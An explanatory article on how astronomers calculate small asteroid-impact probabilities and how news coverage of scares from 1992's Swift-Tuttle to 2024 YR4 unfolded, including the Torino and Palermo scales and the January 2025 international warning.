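# News coverage of small asteroid-impact risks, and whether public alarm leads to harmful policy

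## What does a small chance of an asteroid impact mean?

Near-Earth objects are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to Earth's orbit. Astronomers find them with survey telescopes, calculate their positions over the next century, and publish the chance of a collision whenever they cannot yet rule one out. Nearly all of these chances are tiny and attract no notice. A few times since the 1990s, though, one has set off a worldwide impact scare, meaning a burst of news coverage about a possible impact that astronomers later rule out with further observations.

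Chapman (1999) argued in *The Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* that damaging impacts are so rare that governments will mostly have to deal with predictions rather than actual impacts, and that uncertain or faulty predictions could come to dominate policy makers' concerns. Another fear is that a frightened public might push its government into defences more dangerous than the asteroids. Whether that fear is reasonable depends partly on how dangerous asteroids are, and on what astronomers mean when they announce a 1% or 3% chance of impact.

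### How often asteroids strike, and what they do

Small objects far outnumber large ones, so impacts become rarer as size increases. A rock the size of a car enters the atmosphere about once a year and one the size of a house every few decades, according to the Western Meteor Group's *Impact Hazard & NEO Flux*. The asteroid that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 was roughly house-sized, at about 20 metres across, and released as much energy as about 500,000 tons of TNT. The explosion damaged more than 7,200 buildings and injured more than 1,500 people, according to *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a review for NASA (Borzych, 2025).

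The asteroid 2024 YR4, which in February 2025 briefly had a 3.1% chance of hitting Earth in December 2032, is about 60 metres across. Asteroids of this size are usually compared to the one that burst above Tunguska, Siberia, in 1908, which was very roughly as large and flattened some 2,000 square kilometres of forest. Scientific American's *‘City Killer’ Asteroid’s Earth Impact Risk Rises and Falls Again* (2025) compared the likely effect of 2024 YR4 to a hydrogen bomb, enough to destroy a large city directly underneath. Farnocchia (2025), in *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, a briefing from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), gives an average of about 5,000 years between impacts of this size. Older estimates make them far more frequent, and the disagreement matters for one of the two hazard scales below.

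An asteroid a kilometre or more across could disrupt the global climate. Chapman put the chance of a strike by an asteroid of 1 to 3 kilometres at about one in a thousand per century. That averaged hundreds of deaths a year worldwide, though nearly all would occur in a single catastrophe that most generations would never see. When Chapman wrote, the great majority of dangerous asteroids had not been discovered. Surveys have since found more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre, and none of those is on course to hit in the next hundred years. Most 60-metre objects have still not been found. Borzych cites projections that two new instruments, the Rubin Observatory in Chile and NASA's NEO Surveyor space telescope, will discover about ten times as many near-Earth objects as present telescopes can, so astronomers will probably find objects with a small chance of impact more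 often.

An asteroid either breaks up and explodes in the air or reaches the surface largely intact, depending on its size, speed, material and angle of entry. Rumpf, Lewis and Atkinson (2017), in *Population Vulnerability Models for Asteroid Impact Risk Assessment*, modelled seven ways an impact can kill people. An airburst produces a pressure wave, violent wind and heat. A surface impact can add a crater, ground shaking, falling debris and, at sea, a tsunami. In their case studies, wind, pressure and heat did the most harm, except in deep-water impacts, where the tsunami did. The number of people an asteroid kills therefore depends partly on where it comes down, and could range from none to a great many.

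### How astronomers calculate the chance

The calculation starts with astrometry, the measurement of an object's position against the background stars. Every measurement has some error. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) reports that the asteroid's discovery images, from a survey telescope in Chile, were accurate to about 0.2 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). A smeared image from two days earlier, which astronomers found in the archive, had an error of 1.6 arcseconds along the direction of motion, but it was still useful because it extended the stretch of orbit that the observations covered.

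Astronomers then calculate the asteroid's orbit. Six numbers describe it: its size, its shape, three angles for its orientation, and the asteroid's place on it at a given moment. Software searches for the six numbers whose predicted positions lie closest to the measured ones. It uses a least-squares fit, which squares each mismatch, gives more weight to precise measurements, and makes the total as small as possible.

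Choosing the weights takes judgement. *A practical re-weighting scheme of data fitting* (2026) tested how much a different weighting of the observations of 2024 YR4 would change the calculated orbit and impact probability. Three centres routinely make these calculations: one at JPL, one at the European Space Agency, and NEODyS in Italy. At one point in January 2025, they put the chance of impact at 0.5%, 0.99% and 0.89% respectively. According to Farnocchia, the centres tried to find out why their results differed by comparing, among other things, the weights, the rejection of outlying measurements and timing errors.

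Many slightly different orbits fit the measurements almost equally well, so the result is a range of possible orbits around a best estimate. Software projects all of them forward to the date of the encounter, allowing for the gravity of the Sun, the planets and the Moon. If the true orbit is slightly larger than the best estimate, the asteroid takes slightly longer over each lap, and the delay builds up. By the time of the encounter, the possible positions form a long, thin line along the orbit. *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta* (2025) reports that the plane of 2024 YR4's orbit was well known, and nearly all the remaining uncertainty was in how far along the orbit the asteroid would be. Even after the 2025 observations, the region of sky where it might appear in December 2032 was 2,600 arcseconds long and just over one wide, according to Deen and Lam (2026) in *2024 YR4*.

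The asteroid is a danger only if the line crosses Earth and the asteroid arrives in the fraction of an hour that Earth takes to pass the crossing point. The impact probability is the share of the cloud that ends on Earth, giving more weight to the orbits that fit best. The simplest way to find it is to draw orbits at random from the cloud and follow each one. If 310 out of 10,000 hit Earth, the probability is 3.1%. JPL's monitoring system uses a faster method to calculate the same probability.

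A computed impact probability is only as reliable as its assumptions about measurement errors. Chesley, Chodas and other specialists at JPL and in Italy warned in *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts* (2002) that these probabilities could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, though usually by much less.

### Why the chance often rises before it falls

Earth is about 12,800 kilometres across. Suppose the asteroid's possible positions form a line 1,280,000 kilometres long, with every point equally likely, and Earth lies somewhere on it. Earth covers a hundredth of the line, so the impact probability is 1%. If new observations halve the line and Earth is still on it, the probability rises to 2%. Another halving makes it 4%. The probability rises because Earth covers a larger share of the shorter line, even though the asteroid has not changed course. If a further night's data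 then rules out the part of the line where Earth lies, the probability drops to zero. In practice, positions near the middle of the line are more likely than those at the ends, so the final fall may take a few days.

This does not bias the forecast. When the line halves, Earth has an even chance of being in the discarded part. Of a hundred asteroids at 1%, about fifty drop to zero and fifty rise to 2%, so the average stays at 1%. About one of the hundred eventually hits. A rise from 1% to 2% means the risk has doubled, but it gives no reason to expect another rise. News coverage focuses on the asteroids whose odds have risen, and readers hear little about those ruled out early.

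The published figures for 2024 YR4 follow the rule closely. On 6 January 2025 the uncertainty in its distance from Earth at the 2032 encounter was about 9.6 million kilometres either way, and the impact probability was 0.14%. By 18 February the uncertainty had shrunk by a factor of 21, to 458,000 kilometres, and the probability had grown by a factor of 22, to 3.1%. Specialists expected this kind of rise. Detlef Koschny, who chaired the international group that plans missions against threatening asteroids, told Scientific American that the chance would go on increasing "until the uncertainty area doesn't cross our planet at all." In early February Farnocchia simulated the data that might arrive over the coming weeks and found that the chance would probably fall below 0.1%, but could pass 20% in the worst case.

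### The Torino and Palermo Scales

Two scales turn these probabilities into ratings. The Torino Scale is for the public. Binzel (2000), in *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale*, proposed it as a simple number from 0 to 10, always to go with the date of the encounter. The rating combines an object's impact probability with its energy, which stands in for the damage it could do. NASA words the levels as follows, in shortened form:

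| Level | Heading | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No hazard | The chance is effectively zero, or the object is too small to matter |
| 1 | Normal | Routine discovery; a collision is extremely unlikely |
| 2 | Meriting attention by astronomers | Somewhat close pass; a collision is very unlikely |
| 3–4 | Meriting attention by astronomers | A chance of 1% or more of local (3) or regional (4) destruction |
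| 5–7 | Threatening | Serious but uncertain threat of regional (5) or global (6–7) catastrophe |
| 8–10 | Certain collisions | Local (8), regional (9) or global (10) destruction |

The rating does not depend on how soon the impact would come, but the wording for levels 3 and 4 recommends attention from the public and officials only if the encounter is less than ten years away. Ratings above 1 are very rare. Deen and Lam count only two before 2024 YR4 reached level 3: 2004 VD17, at level 2 for three months in 2006, and the much larger Apophis, at level 4 for a week in 2004. Chesley and colleagues point out that any impact below one megaton rates 0, however probable it is. By that rule, the Chelyabinsk asteroid would have rated 0 even if astronomers had known in advance that it would hit.

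Chesley and colleagues designed the Palermo Scale for specialists who must decide which objects to observe next. It compares one object's impact probability with the background risk, which is the chance that any object of the same energy or more, known or unknown, hits Earth over the same period. The formula is

PS = log₁₀ [ PI ÷ (fB × T) ]

where PI is the impact probability, T is the number of years until the possible impact, and fB is the yearly rate of impacts with at least the energy E, in megatons:

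fB = 0.03 × E^(−4/5)

The scale is logarithmic, so each whole step is a factor of ten. An object rated −2 is a hundredth as likely to hit as something from the background, one rated 0 is equally likely, and one rated +2 is a hundred times as likely. JPL's guide, *The Palermo Technical Impact Hazard Scale*, recommends careful monitoring between −2 and 0 and some concern above 0.

When the estimated risk from 2024 YR4 peaked on 18 February 2025, JPL assumed that the asteroid had a diameter of 55 metres and a mass of about 220 million kilograms. It would have approached at 13 kilometres a second, and Earth's gravity would have raised that to 17 at impact. Half the mass times the square of the impact speed gives an energy of about 7.6 megatons. For that energy, the formula gives a background rate of 0.0059 impacts a year, or one in about 170 years. The possible impact date, 22 December 2032,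 was 7.84 years away, so the background risk over that period was 0.0059 × 7.84, or about 4.6%. The asteroid's own risk was 3.1%, about two-thirds of that. With less rounding, the ratio of 3.07% to 4.64% is 0.66, and its logarithm is −0.18, the value JPL published. The James Webb Space Telescope later measured the diameter at about 60 metres, but the extra mass would have raised the result only to about −0.1.

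On the Palermo Scale, the most threatening asteroid in twenty years was a smaller danger than the ordinary background risk, which nobody was reporting. That conclusion depends on an estimate of one impact every 170 years. Chesley and colleagues fitted their formula to a 1994 estimate that rested largely on counts of craters on the Moon. Farnocchia's interval of 5,000 years is about thirty times longer. Using that rate, the background risk up to 2032 falls to about 0.16%, the asteroid's chance of impact is some twenty times greater than the background, and the Palermo value is about +1.3. Tunguska slightly favours the older figure, since an event that happens once in 5,000 years had only a 2% or 3% chance of occurring in the last 118 years. But that is one event, of uncertain size. Farnocchia's own interpretation was that a 1% chance of impact from an asteroid this big should arise about once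 in 50 years. So although it was correct to report that the asteroid was "below the background risk" on the Palermo Scale, this was weak grounds for reassurance.

### A wrong warning and a right forecast that ends in a miss

People use "false alarm" for two different kinds of asteroid announcement. One is a warning that was already wrong when it was issued. In March 1998, an official astronomical circular announced that the asteroid 1997 XF11, more than a kilometre wide, would pass extremely close to Earth in 2028, and an accompanying press statement did not rule out a collision. Other astronomers inferred from the wording that the chance of impact was at least one in a thousand. Chapman reports that two JPL scientists, using only the observations available up to early February, calculated that the chance was effectively zero. A proper calculation from existing data would therefore have shown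 that the warning was wrong.

The 3.1% for 2024 YR4 was not that kind of mistake. When JPL's figure peaked, separate calculations by the European centre and NEODyS gave 2.8% and 2.3%. Within days, larger telescopes had supplied better positions, and the International Asteroid Warning Network's closing notice (IAWN, 2025) put the chance at 0.004%. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) has since ruled out any collision with Earth for the next century. These results don't make the earlier number wrong, because a sound forecast of 3% should end in a miss about 97 times in 100. Rayl (2005) reported that Binzel compared the procedure with storm tracking, in which forecasters redraw the expected path as data come in, and a town that the storm misses did not necessarily receive a bad forecast.

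Weather services can check their forecasts by counting how often it rains when they give a 30% chance. Astronomers cannot yet do this for asteroids, because they have made so few forecasts above 1% for objects big enough to do damage. They have predicted real impacts, beginning in 2008 with a four-metre rock that burned up over Sudan about 20 hours after its discovery. But up to September 2026, every such object was under ten metres across and was discovered only hours before impact. These predictions are good evidence for the orbital mechanics, but they do not show that a forecast of 3% is exactly right. The best available test of that is whether independent centres' calculations agree.

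### From coverage to harm

News of a small impact risk leads to harmful policy only if three things happen in turn. The coverage must alarm many people, their alarm must move a government to do something it would not otherwise have done, and that measure must do more damage than it prevents. Each step needs separate evidence. The second is hard to prove because a government can have other reasons for acting. Chapman noted, for example, that critics already doubted the motives of former Cold War weapons scientists who had taken up asteroid defence.

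Much of the argument depends on words that people use loosely. Public alarm means widespread worry about a danger, which shows up in surveys, internet searches, enquiries to observatories or demands for action. Panic is much stronger, and means flight or other behaviour in which people lose their ordinary judgement and concern for others. Someone who reads that an asteroid may hit in 2032, sleeps badly and writes to a space agency is alarmed. A family that leaves a threatened district in an orderly way and takes an elderly neighbour along is frightened with good reason, but has not panicked.

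A policy overreaction is a government measure whose costs or dangers exceed its benefits, judged by what could be known at the time. The last condition matters a great deal for asteroids, because nearly every asteroid forecast to have a chance of hitting Earth will miss. Suppose that in early 2025 a government had paid for preliminary work on a mission to deflect 2024 YR4. Whether that was an overreaction would depend on whether the work was worth its price, and whether it brought dangers of its own, when the chance of losing a city was about 3% and might still have risen. The later news that the asteroid would pass safely would not change that judgment.

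## How were earlier impact scares reported?

The procedures that astronomers followed for 2024 YR4 grew out of a dozen years of awkward publicity, beginning with a comet in 1992. By 2003 newspapers were reporting an impact scare about once a year. That year the NASA scientist David Morrison published, in *2003 QQ47*, an extract from a book chapter he had written with three colleagues (Morrison 2003). The extract reviewed five cases and found that communication had failed in a different way each time. Morrison and his colleagues had picked cases that went wrong, and they thought much of the other press coverage was excellent.

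### Comet Swift-Tuttle, 1992

Brian Marsden, of the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics, ran the office that collects measurements of comets and asteroids from observers worldwide. In 1992 he was working on the orbit of Swift-Tuttle, a comet then returning after more than a century. According to Chapman, Marsden made a rough calculation while talking to a Boston Globe reporter that the comet had a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting Earth on its next visit, in 2126. He repeated the figure to the New York Times. Time's *Heads Up* reported the odds and suggested that nuclear warheads might be the only defense if the comet was on a collision course.

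Marsden explained that the comet would hit Earth only if it made its closest approach to the Sun within a specific three-minute interval on 26 July 2126. His odds of one in 10,000 implied that the date was uncertain by about three weeks, which is roughly 10,000 times as long. His forecast for the 1992 return had been off by a day, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Earth in a Cosmic Shooting Gallery* pointed out that a one-day error in 2126 would be enough for the comet to miss. By the end of December, the newspaper was already describing the "killer comet" as media hype that had come and gone.

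Don Yeomans, an orbit specialist at JPL, showed that Earth was safe. He and Marsden argued in public, and Newsweek featured the quarrel in a cover article called "Doomsday Science". According to Chapman, specialists agreed that Marsden's estimate was too simplified to be right, though Marsden never fully accepted this. The reporters had quoted a leading authority correctly, but Marsden had made the mistake of giving them a number that no colleague had checked.

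### 1997 XF11, March 1998

Jim Scotti of the University of Arizona discovered 1997 XF11 on 6 December 1997. Marsden's office put it on a list of 108 potentially hazardous asteroids, and by February he had calculated that it would pass Earth in October 2028 at about twice the Moon's distance. In early March an observer in Texas sent new positions, which lowered the best estimate of the miss distance to 46,000 kilometres from the centre of the Earth. This was closer than any pass Marsden could remember for an asteroid of this size.

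On the afternoon of 11 March, Marsden published a circular for astronomers, asking for more observations and stating that the asteroid was "virtually certain" to come closer than the Moon. The circular did not mention a collision. But Marsden knew that science journalists subscribed to it and had prepared a press sheet in plainer language, which described the chance of a collision as small but "not entirely out of the question". Stephen Maran, press officer of the American Astronomical Society, e-mailed the sheet to his list of journalists within half an hour. Sawyer reported in the Washington Post (*Asteroid Far-Miss Moves Astronomers to Rethink System*) that Marsden had not meant to spread the news so widely or so fast, and that Maran had talked him into it.

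Neither document gave odds, but astronomers could work them out. Marsden's figures seemed to mean that the asteroid could pass anywhere within about 300,000 kilometres of Earth. Earth would cover about one part in 2,200 of a disc with that radius, and the asteroid was likelier to pass near the middle than near the edge, so the chance of impact came to about one in a thousand. Alan Harris of JPL e-mailed this conclusion to nine colleagues within two hours.

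The New York Times ran the story on its front page on 12 March under the headline "Asteroid Is Expected to Make A Pass Close to Earth in 2028". The Washington Post ran its report on an inside page, according to NDTV's *An Asteroid Was Streaking Towards Earth. A Collision Seemed All Too Possible* (2017). Other coverage was more alarming. An Associated Press story, published by CBS News as *Huge Asteroid Headed For Earth*, opened with the possibility of a collision and quoted Jack Hills, an asteroid specialist at Los Alamos National Laboratory: "It scares me. It really does." Further down, the story described the chance of a collision as small and gave the most likely miss distance and the margin of error. Time's *Asteroids* reported Hills's calculations that an impact would cause a 300,000-megaton explosion and, if it happened in an ocean, a wave hundreds of feet high.

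Meanwhile, Yeomans and his JPL colleague Paul Chodas had asked Marsden for the Texas measurements. They had already found from the older data that the chance of impact was effectively zero, and they confirmed it in 15 minutes with the new measurements. "That's zero folks," Yeomans wrote to colleagues that evening, five hours after the circular.

The difference came from the shape of the uncertainty, nearly all of which lay along the orbit, as with 2024 YR4. Chodas and Yeomans (1998), in *Could Asteroid 1997 XF11 Collide with Earth?*, reported that the possible passing points formed an ellipse more than a thousand times longer than it was wide. Its length made the miss distance very hard to predict. But even the nearest part of the ellipse was about 28,000 kilometres from the centre of the Earth, more than four times Earth's radius, so the asteroid would miss whether it arrived early or late.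 The figure of one in a thousand came from treating this long, thin ellipse, which ran past Earth, as a disc with Earth near its middle.

The probability was below 1 in 10³⁰⁰, too small for Chodas's computer to represent. Chapman thought that Yeomans, too, had spoken rashly. A software error had led the JPL pair to plot the ellipse at right angles to the correct direction. The error did not affect the probability, but it showed how easily people make mistakes when they hurry, and the chance of such a mistake is far greater than 1 in 10³⁰⁰. Chapman preferred the statement of a NASA official who simply told reporters that the asteroid was "not going to hit".

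Two colleagues asked Marsden that evening to issue a correction, and he refused. At midday on 12 March Chapman telephoned and begged him to compare notes with Yeomans, again without success. Marsden's office gave Sawyer a more favourable account, saying that he and his staff were busy with television interviews all day and heard of JPL's result late, from reporters. Chapman's account of the call is first-hand but hardly neutral, because the New York Times had quoted him in 1992 on what Swift-Tuttle would do to Earth, and he was embarrassed when the danger was ruled out.

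That afternoon Eleanor Helin's team at JPL found the asteroid on films taken at Palomar Observatory in California in 1990. With positions spanning eight years, astronomers could calculate the orbit much more accurately, and it showed a miss distance of about 960,000 kilometres. By the end of the day, little more than 24 hours after the scare began, Marsden and JPL had both announced that there would be no collision.

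The New York Post's headline the next morning was "Kiss Your Asteroid Goodbye!" Time's *Asteroid vs. Earth* described Marsden as having "egg on his face". Some people distrusted the retraction more than the warning. In the newspaper column *Asteroid Conundrum*, Ventura (1998) called what had happened to the news "both disturbing and dishonest".

### Did the old photographs settle the matter?

Most reports credited the 1990 films with ruling out an impact. Sawyer called them "the big breakthrough", and Time gave the same account. But JPL's 12 March press release, *Asteroid Will Miss Earth by "Comfortable Distance" in 2028* (1998), had reported that Yeomans and Chodas found a zero probability of impact before anyone located the films.

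NASA's *1997XF11 and Its Possible Hazard to the Earth* (1998), by ten specialists including Chapman, Chodas and Yeomans, argued that a few weeks of observations would have been enough to rule out an impact in 2028 "had anyone done the calculations". It called Marsden's statement about a collision "largely subjective" because his office had not calculated a probability. Karri Muinonen in Helsinki, using a different method, found that the measurements made by 22 December 1997 already put the chance below 1 in 10⁴². In a circular of 18 April, quoted in Chapman's *The Asteroid Impact Scare of Mid-March 1998* (1998), Marsden accepted that by 23 December it was "already evident" that the asteroid could not hit in 2028, barring highly unusual effects. Old photographs of the asteroid greatly changed the expected miss distance but hardly changed the chance of a collision in 2028. Chapman worried that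 the popular belief that these photographs had ruled out an impact would lead officials to pay for more photograph searches, when better calculations from existing data might often do more good.

Marsden defended himself in a talk to the British Astronomical Association, published as *1997 XF11* (Marsden, 1999). He complained that astronomers had ignored an intriguing object for months. His announcement ended the neglect, and Helin's team knew where to look because Marsden's office had posted the asteroid's predicted positions for 1990. He called this "science working at its best". He conceded that "virtually certain" had been "perhaps a little strong", since Muinonen had put the chance of a pass inside the Moon's distance at 72%.

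Marsden also argued that an impact had been possible in a later year. Earth's gravity would bend the asteroid's path in 2028 and change its orbital period from 1.73 years to anything between about 1.53 and 1.99. If the new period were nine-fifths of a year (1.8 years), the asteroid would complete five orbits in nine years and meet Earth again in October 2037. A period of twelve-sevenths of a year would bring it back in 2040. Astronomers call the narrow zones that lead to such a return keyholes. Marsden put the chance of an eventual collision at almost 1 in 100,000, and Chodas agreed that the asteroid had about that chance of passing through one of the keyholes. The old films therefore ruled out a real risk, but nobody knew about it on 11 March, and it was a hundred times smaller than the one in the news.

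Whether a 1 in 100,000 chance of impact was worth announcing depends on what it is compared with. Marsden found it perhaps a hundred times larger than the chance that an unknown two-kilometre asteroid would hit in any single year, while Chapman found it much smaller than the chance of a hit by any undiscovered asteroid wider than a kilometre over the next 50 years. Chapman's comparison is closer to the one the Palermo Scale later adopted, and it makes more sense for a danger four decades away, because people are exposed to unknown asteroids throughout the wait.

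Many astronomers blamed the press sheet. Tony Reichhardt, in Columbia University's *Run for your lives! (Uh, never mind.)* (1998), found that most asteroid researchers thought it was a mistake, including some who otherwise defended Marsden. Marsden himself admitted that this part of his strategy "needs rethinking". But Chapman notes that the New York Times and the Dallas Morning News had started on the story from the circular alone, so holding back the sheet would not have kept the story quiet. He mainly blamed the scientists and thought the headlines were fully warranted, because the source was as official as any in the world. That seems right for the first day's coverage, though reporters made their own error on the second day by crediting the films.

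Much of the fault did not lie with any one person. The data that ruled out an impact had been on Marsden's website for more than two months, but the experts with suitable software had been neither funded nor told to check it. NASA officials had wrongly assumed that Marsden could calculate impact probabilities himself. Marsden and Chapman at least agreed that this work had been neglected.

### 1999 AN10 and the Torino Scale

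The obvious lesson was to consult colleagues before going public, but the next case showed that this had risks too. In January 1999 an American survey found 1999 AN10, an asteroid about a mile wide. Andrea Milani and colleagues at the University of Pisa calculated that it might pass through a keyhole in 2027 and hit Earth decades later. Chapman gives the odds as about one in a billion, while Morrison says only that they were below one in a million. Milani sent their paper to several colleagues and, when none objected within two weeks, put it on his website without publicity.

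In mid-April Benny Peiser, an anthropologist in Liverpool who ran an internet newsletter about impacts, came across the paper and alleged a cover-up. Newspapers around the world took up the story. Morrison recalls that the coverage was mostly about whether astronomers would conspire to hide a possible impact, and hardly about the impact itself. The scare came from Peiser's accusation and from reporters who were more interested in it than in the odds of an impact. Milani is hard to fault, since he had done what Marsden's critics wanted and had kept officials of the International Astronomical Union (IAU) informed.

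Milani asked his colleagues for better rules. At a workshop in Turin in June 1999, he showed a slide covered by an opaque sheet, said it described another asteroid with some chance of hitting Earth in the next century, and asked what he should do. On the last day, after the group had drafted its guidelines, he applied them to the asteroid and removed the sheet. The asteroid, 1998 OX4, was only a couple of hundred metres across and had less than a one-in-a-million chance of hitting, so the new rules required neither a review nor an announcement. The IAU soon set up a technical committee that promised to review more serious predictions within 72 hours.

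The same workshop endorsed the Torino Scale. Richard Binzel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had first proposed a five-point index in 1997, and had rated 1997 XF11 at 3.5 on it, higher than he had imagined any asteroid would score. He based that rating on the mistaken estimate of a one-in-a-thousand chance of impact. Binzel consulted other astronomers and science journalists and extended the index to run from 0 to 10. For asteroids a kilometre wide, he set the boundary between 0 and 1 at a one-in-a-million chance of impact, a common threshold in risk assessment. He expected astronomers to use only 0 and 1 in practice, and meant the higher ratings mainly to help people learn about the hazard.

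### Automatic monitoring and 2002 NT7

The 72-hour review was soon tested. In 2000 astronomers found that 2000 SG344, a very small object that may have been a spent rocket stage, had a 1 in 500 chance of hitting Earth. The committee confirmed the figure on a Friday afternoon, and JPL and the IAU published it at once. Within hours new observations ruled out the impact, but nobody was on duty to correct the statements over the weekend. The press had reported an accurate announcement. The problem was the rule, which required publication as soon as the review ended even though better data were arriving every day, and the IAU was urged to apply it less strictly.

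By 2002, JPL's Sentry system and the Italian NEODyS were automatically calculating impact probabilities, a check nobody had done for 1997 XF11, and posting them on public web pages. On 18 July both listed 2002 NT7, a newly found asteroid about two kilometres wide, with a chance of around 1 in 100,000 of hitting Earth in 2019. It rated 0 on the Torino Scale but was close to rating 1. The astronomers decided against a formal review or a public statement and waited for more data.

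On 24 July the BBC reported that the asteroid was "on a collision course with Earth". Yeomans gave six interviews to BBC reporters in one evening and found that most of them began by assuming there would be an impact. Two days later, observations ruled out a collision in 2019, and by 1 August further observations had also ruled out one in 2060, which had been even less likely.

Mulligan and Chapman, in *Communicating about Cosmic Catastrophes*, traced the excitement to the Palermo Scale, on which 2002 NT7 was the first asteroid to score above zero. Asteroids that big hit so seldom that the background risk over 17 years was only about 1 in 100,000, so even a very unlikely impact could score above zero. Peiser's newsletter and several large news organisations presented the rating as a historic first. But specialists had introduced the scale only about a year earlier, and Mulligan and Chapman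 compared the claim to naming the century's worst transport disaster within its first year.

The reporters carry most of the blame here, because nothing on the web pages supported the phrase "on a collision course". The British astronomer Duncan Steel thought their editors were partly responsible, since an asteroid story had to be sensational to get printed in Britain. The astronomers had also left the numbers in public view without an explanation. Morrison and colleagues concluded that scientists should keep a sober statement ready for such cases, and noted that no one had proposed keeping the predictions secret.

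### 2003 QQ47

A press release from the Near Earth Object Information Centre, which the British government funded, caused the next scare. It concerned 2003 QQ47, an asteroid about 1.2 kilometres across. After several days of observations, the asteroid had a 1 in 909,000 chance of hitting Earth in March 2014, just enough for a 1 on the Torino Scale. Other new asteroids had received the same rating and lost it within days. The centre nevertheless issued the release on 2 September, and headlines included "Armageddon set for March 21, 2014" and "Earth is Doomed". By the end of that day new observations had ruled out the impact, and the centre withdrew the release on 3 September.

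The centre's project manager, Kevin Yates, argued that sharing such information openly would help dispel the belief that governments would hide a dangerous asteroid. The centre added that almost all the coverage had included the odds and the advice that the rating would probably fall. Peiser, who had accused Milani of secrecy four years before, now accused the centre of making it official policy to cry wolf. The centre's facts were correct, and its worry about secrecy was reasonable after the AN10 affair, but the odds were already on a public website. By choosing this asteroid for a press release, the centre led newspapers to believe that it mattered more than the others. Headline writers then added certainty that was not in the release.

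The wording of the Torino Scale had not helped. Level 1 was for events that merit "careful monitoring", which sounds like a warning to a newspaper reader. Mulligan and Chapman had already objected that the phrase was meant for astronomers, since nobody expects the public to monitor an asteroid. Thomas (2003), in *Near miss or normal?*, reported that Binzel wanted to relabel the level "Normal". "Nobody should lose sleep over an asteroid in the zero or one category," he told her. Other astronomers wanted the scale to reflect how long an object had been observed, and some wanted to abolish it.

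### Apophis, 2004

Before December 2004, no asteroid had rated higher than 1 on the Torino scale. That month Apophis, which is more than 300 metres across, reached level 4 as its chance of hitting Earth on 13 April 2029 climbed to 2.7%, about 25,000 times the peak figure for 2003 QQ47. Astronomers then found Apophis on images taken in March 2004, which ruled out a collision in 2029. In 1998, newspapers had mistakenly reported that old images ended the danger from a different asteroid.

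Neither the astronomers nor the press offices had made a mistake. The forecast was sound at the time, and anyone could follow it on the public risk pages. But Apophis is a poor test of how the media would treat a serious warning, because the odds peaked the same week that the Indian Ocean tsunami struck, on 26 December. News of a possible disaster in 2029 had to compete for coverage with one that had just killed more than 200,000 people. *The Impact Hazard Assessment for Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* ranks Apophis as the most significant impact hazard before 2024 YR4.

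In 2005 astronomers reworded the Torino Scale, and level 1 became "Normal", as Binzel had proposed.

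## What happened when asteroid 2024 YR4 reached a 3% chance of impact?

For twenty years after Apophis, no asteroid reached level 3 on the Torino Scale. In that time, space agencies and the United Nations set up a warning network and a planning group, and agreed on what each would do if one reached that level. They had used these procedures only in exercises until January 2025, when 2024 YR4 triggered them. The Apophis scare had lasted about a week, but this one lasted almost a month, long enough for the press to follow every change in the odds.

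### The first month

The asteroid passed Earth unnoticed on Christmas Day 2024, at 2.2 times the distance of the Moon, because it was coming out of the daytime sky, where telescopes on the ground cannot see asteroids. Two days later ATLAS, a NASA-funded survey telescope in Chile, detected it. Larry Denneau, the astronomer who reported it, did not know it was unusual. Observers in Arizona, Australia and Japan, including an amateur with a 26-centimetre telescope, confirmed it within hours. The three monitoring centres soon calculated a chance of about 0.05% that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032. By 30 December it rated 1 on the Torino Scale, a level that two or three asteroids reach each year.

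Radar might have ended the scare early, because an echo measures an asteroid's distance directly and so pins down its orbit far faster than photographs can. But the Goldstone dish in California could have reached 2024 YR4 only until about 29 December, and its three operators were away for the holidays then, with no reason to think the object urgent. The more powerful Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico had collapsed in 2020. Borzych, the US Air Force colonel who reviewed the episode for NASA, judged that Arecibo would have had a reasonable chance of keeping the asteroid from ever reaching level 3. Farnocchia told him that by 2 January Arecibo could have matched the precision that other telescopes took until May to achieve. Much of the scare therefore came from a lack of equipment. Binzel described the general problem to Griffin in *Why we should get used to being worried about asteroids*, saying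 that astronomers can now discover small, distant objects that they cannot follow for long.

Wildfires closed JPL in early January, and Farnocchia continued the American calculations from his house in Idaho. He told Kelly Fast, NASA's acting planetary defence officer, to expect the chance of impact to reach 1% in late February or early March. The chance rose faster than that because the range of the asteroid's possible positions was shrinking but still included Earth. On 22 January Fast warned her superiors that it could reach 1% within weeks. Paul Chodas thought it might go as high as 4% or 5% "before (hopefully) dropping to zero".

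### The first formal warning

On 27 January, after a small revision to the orbit, all three centres put the chance of impact above 1%. That round number has no physical significance, but several sets of rules use it as a threshold, so the revision triggered them all at once. Above 1%, an asteroid of this size moves from level 1 to level 3 on the Torino Scale, and a NASA directive requires the agency to notify the rest of the US government. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a worldwide group of observers and modellers that NASA coordinates, must also issue a warning if the object is wider than 10 metres.

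On the evening of 28 January, Fast e-mailed NASA's leaders and the Federal Emergency Management Agency, then the White House science office, the Space Force and the State Department. Her message included the words "This is not an exercise." A new president had taken office eight days earlier, and NASA had a little trouble working out who to notify. The next evening Fast, who is also IAWN's coordinating officer, sent the international warning to the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs and the space agencies' planning group. The UN office passed it on to member states on 30 January.

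The warning, IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), put the chance of impact at 1.3% and the chance of a safe pass at almost 99%. The asteroid was probably between 40 and 90 metres across, and at the larger end of that range it could cause blast damage up to 50 kilometres from the impact site. IAWN told readers from the first day that the chance could rise to "a couple tens of percent" before the asteroid faded from view in April, though it was more likely to fall back below 1%. The warning twice misnames the asteroid as 2025 YR4, but is otherwise a great improvement on Marsden's press sheet of 1998, which gave no odds.

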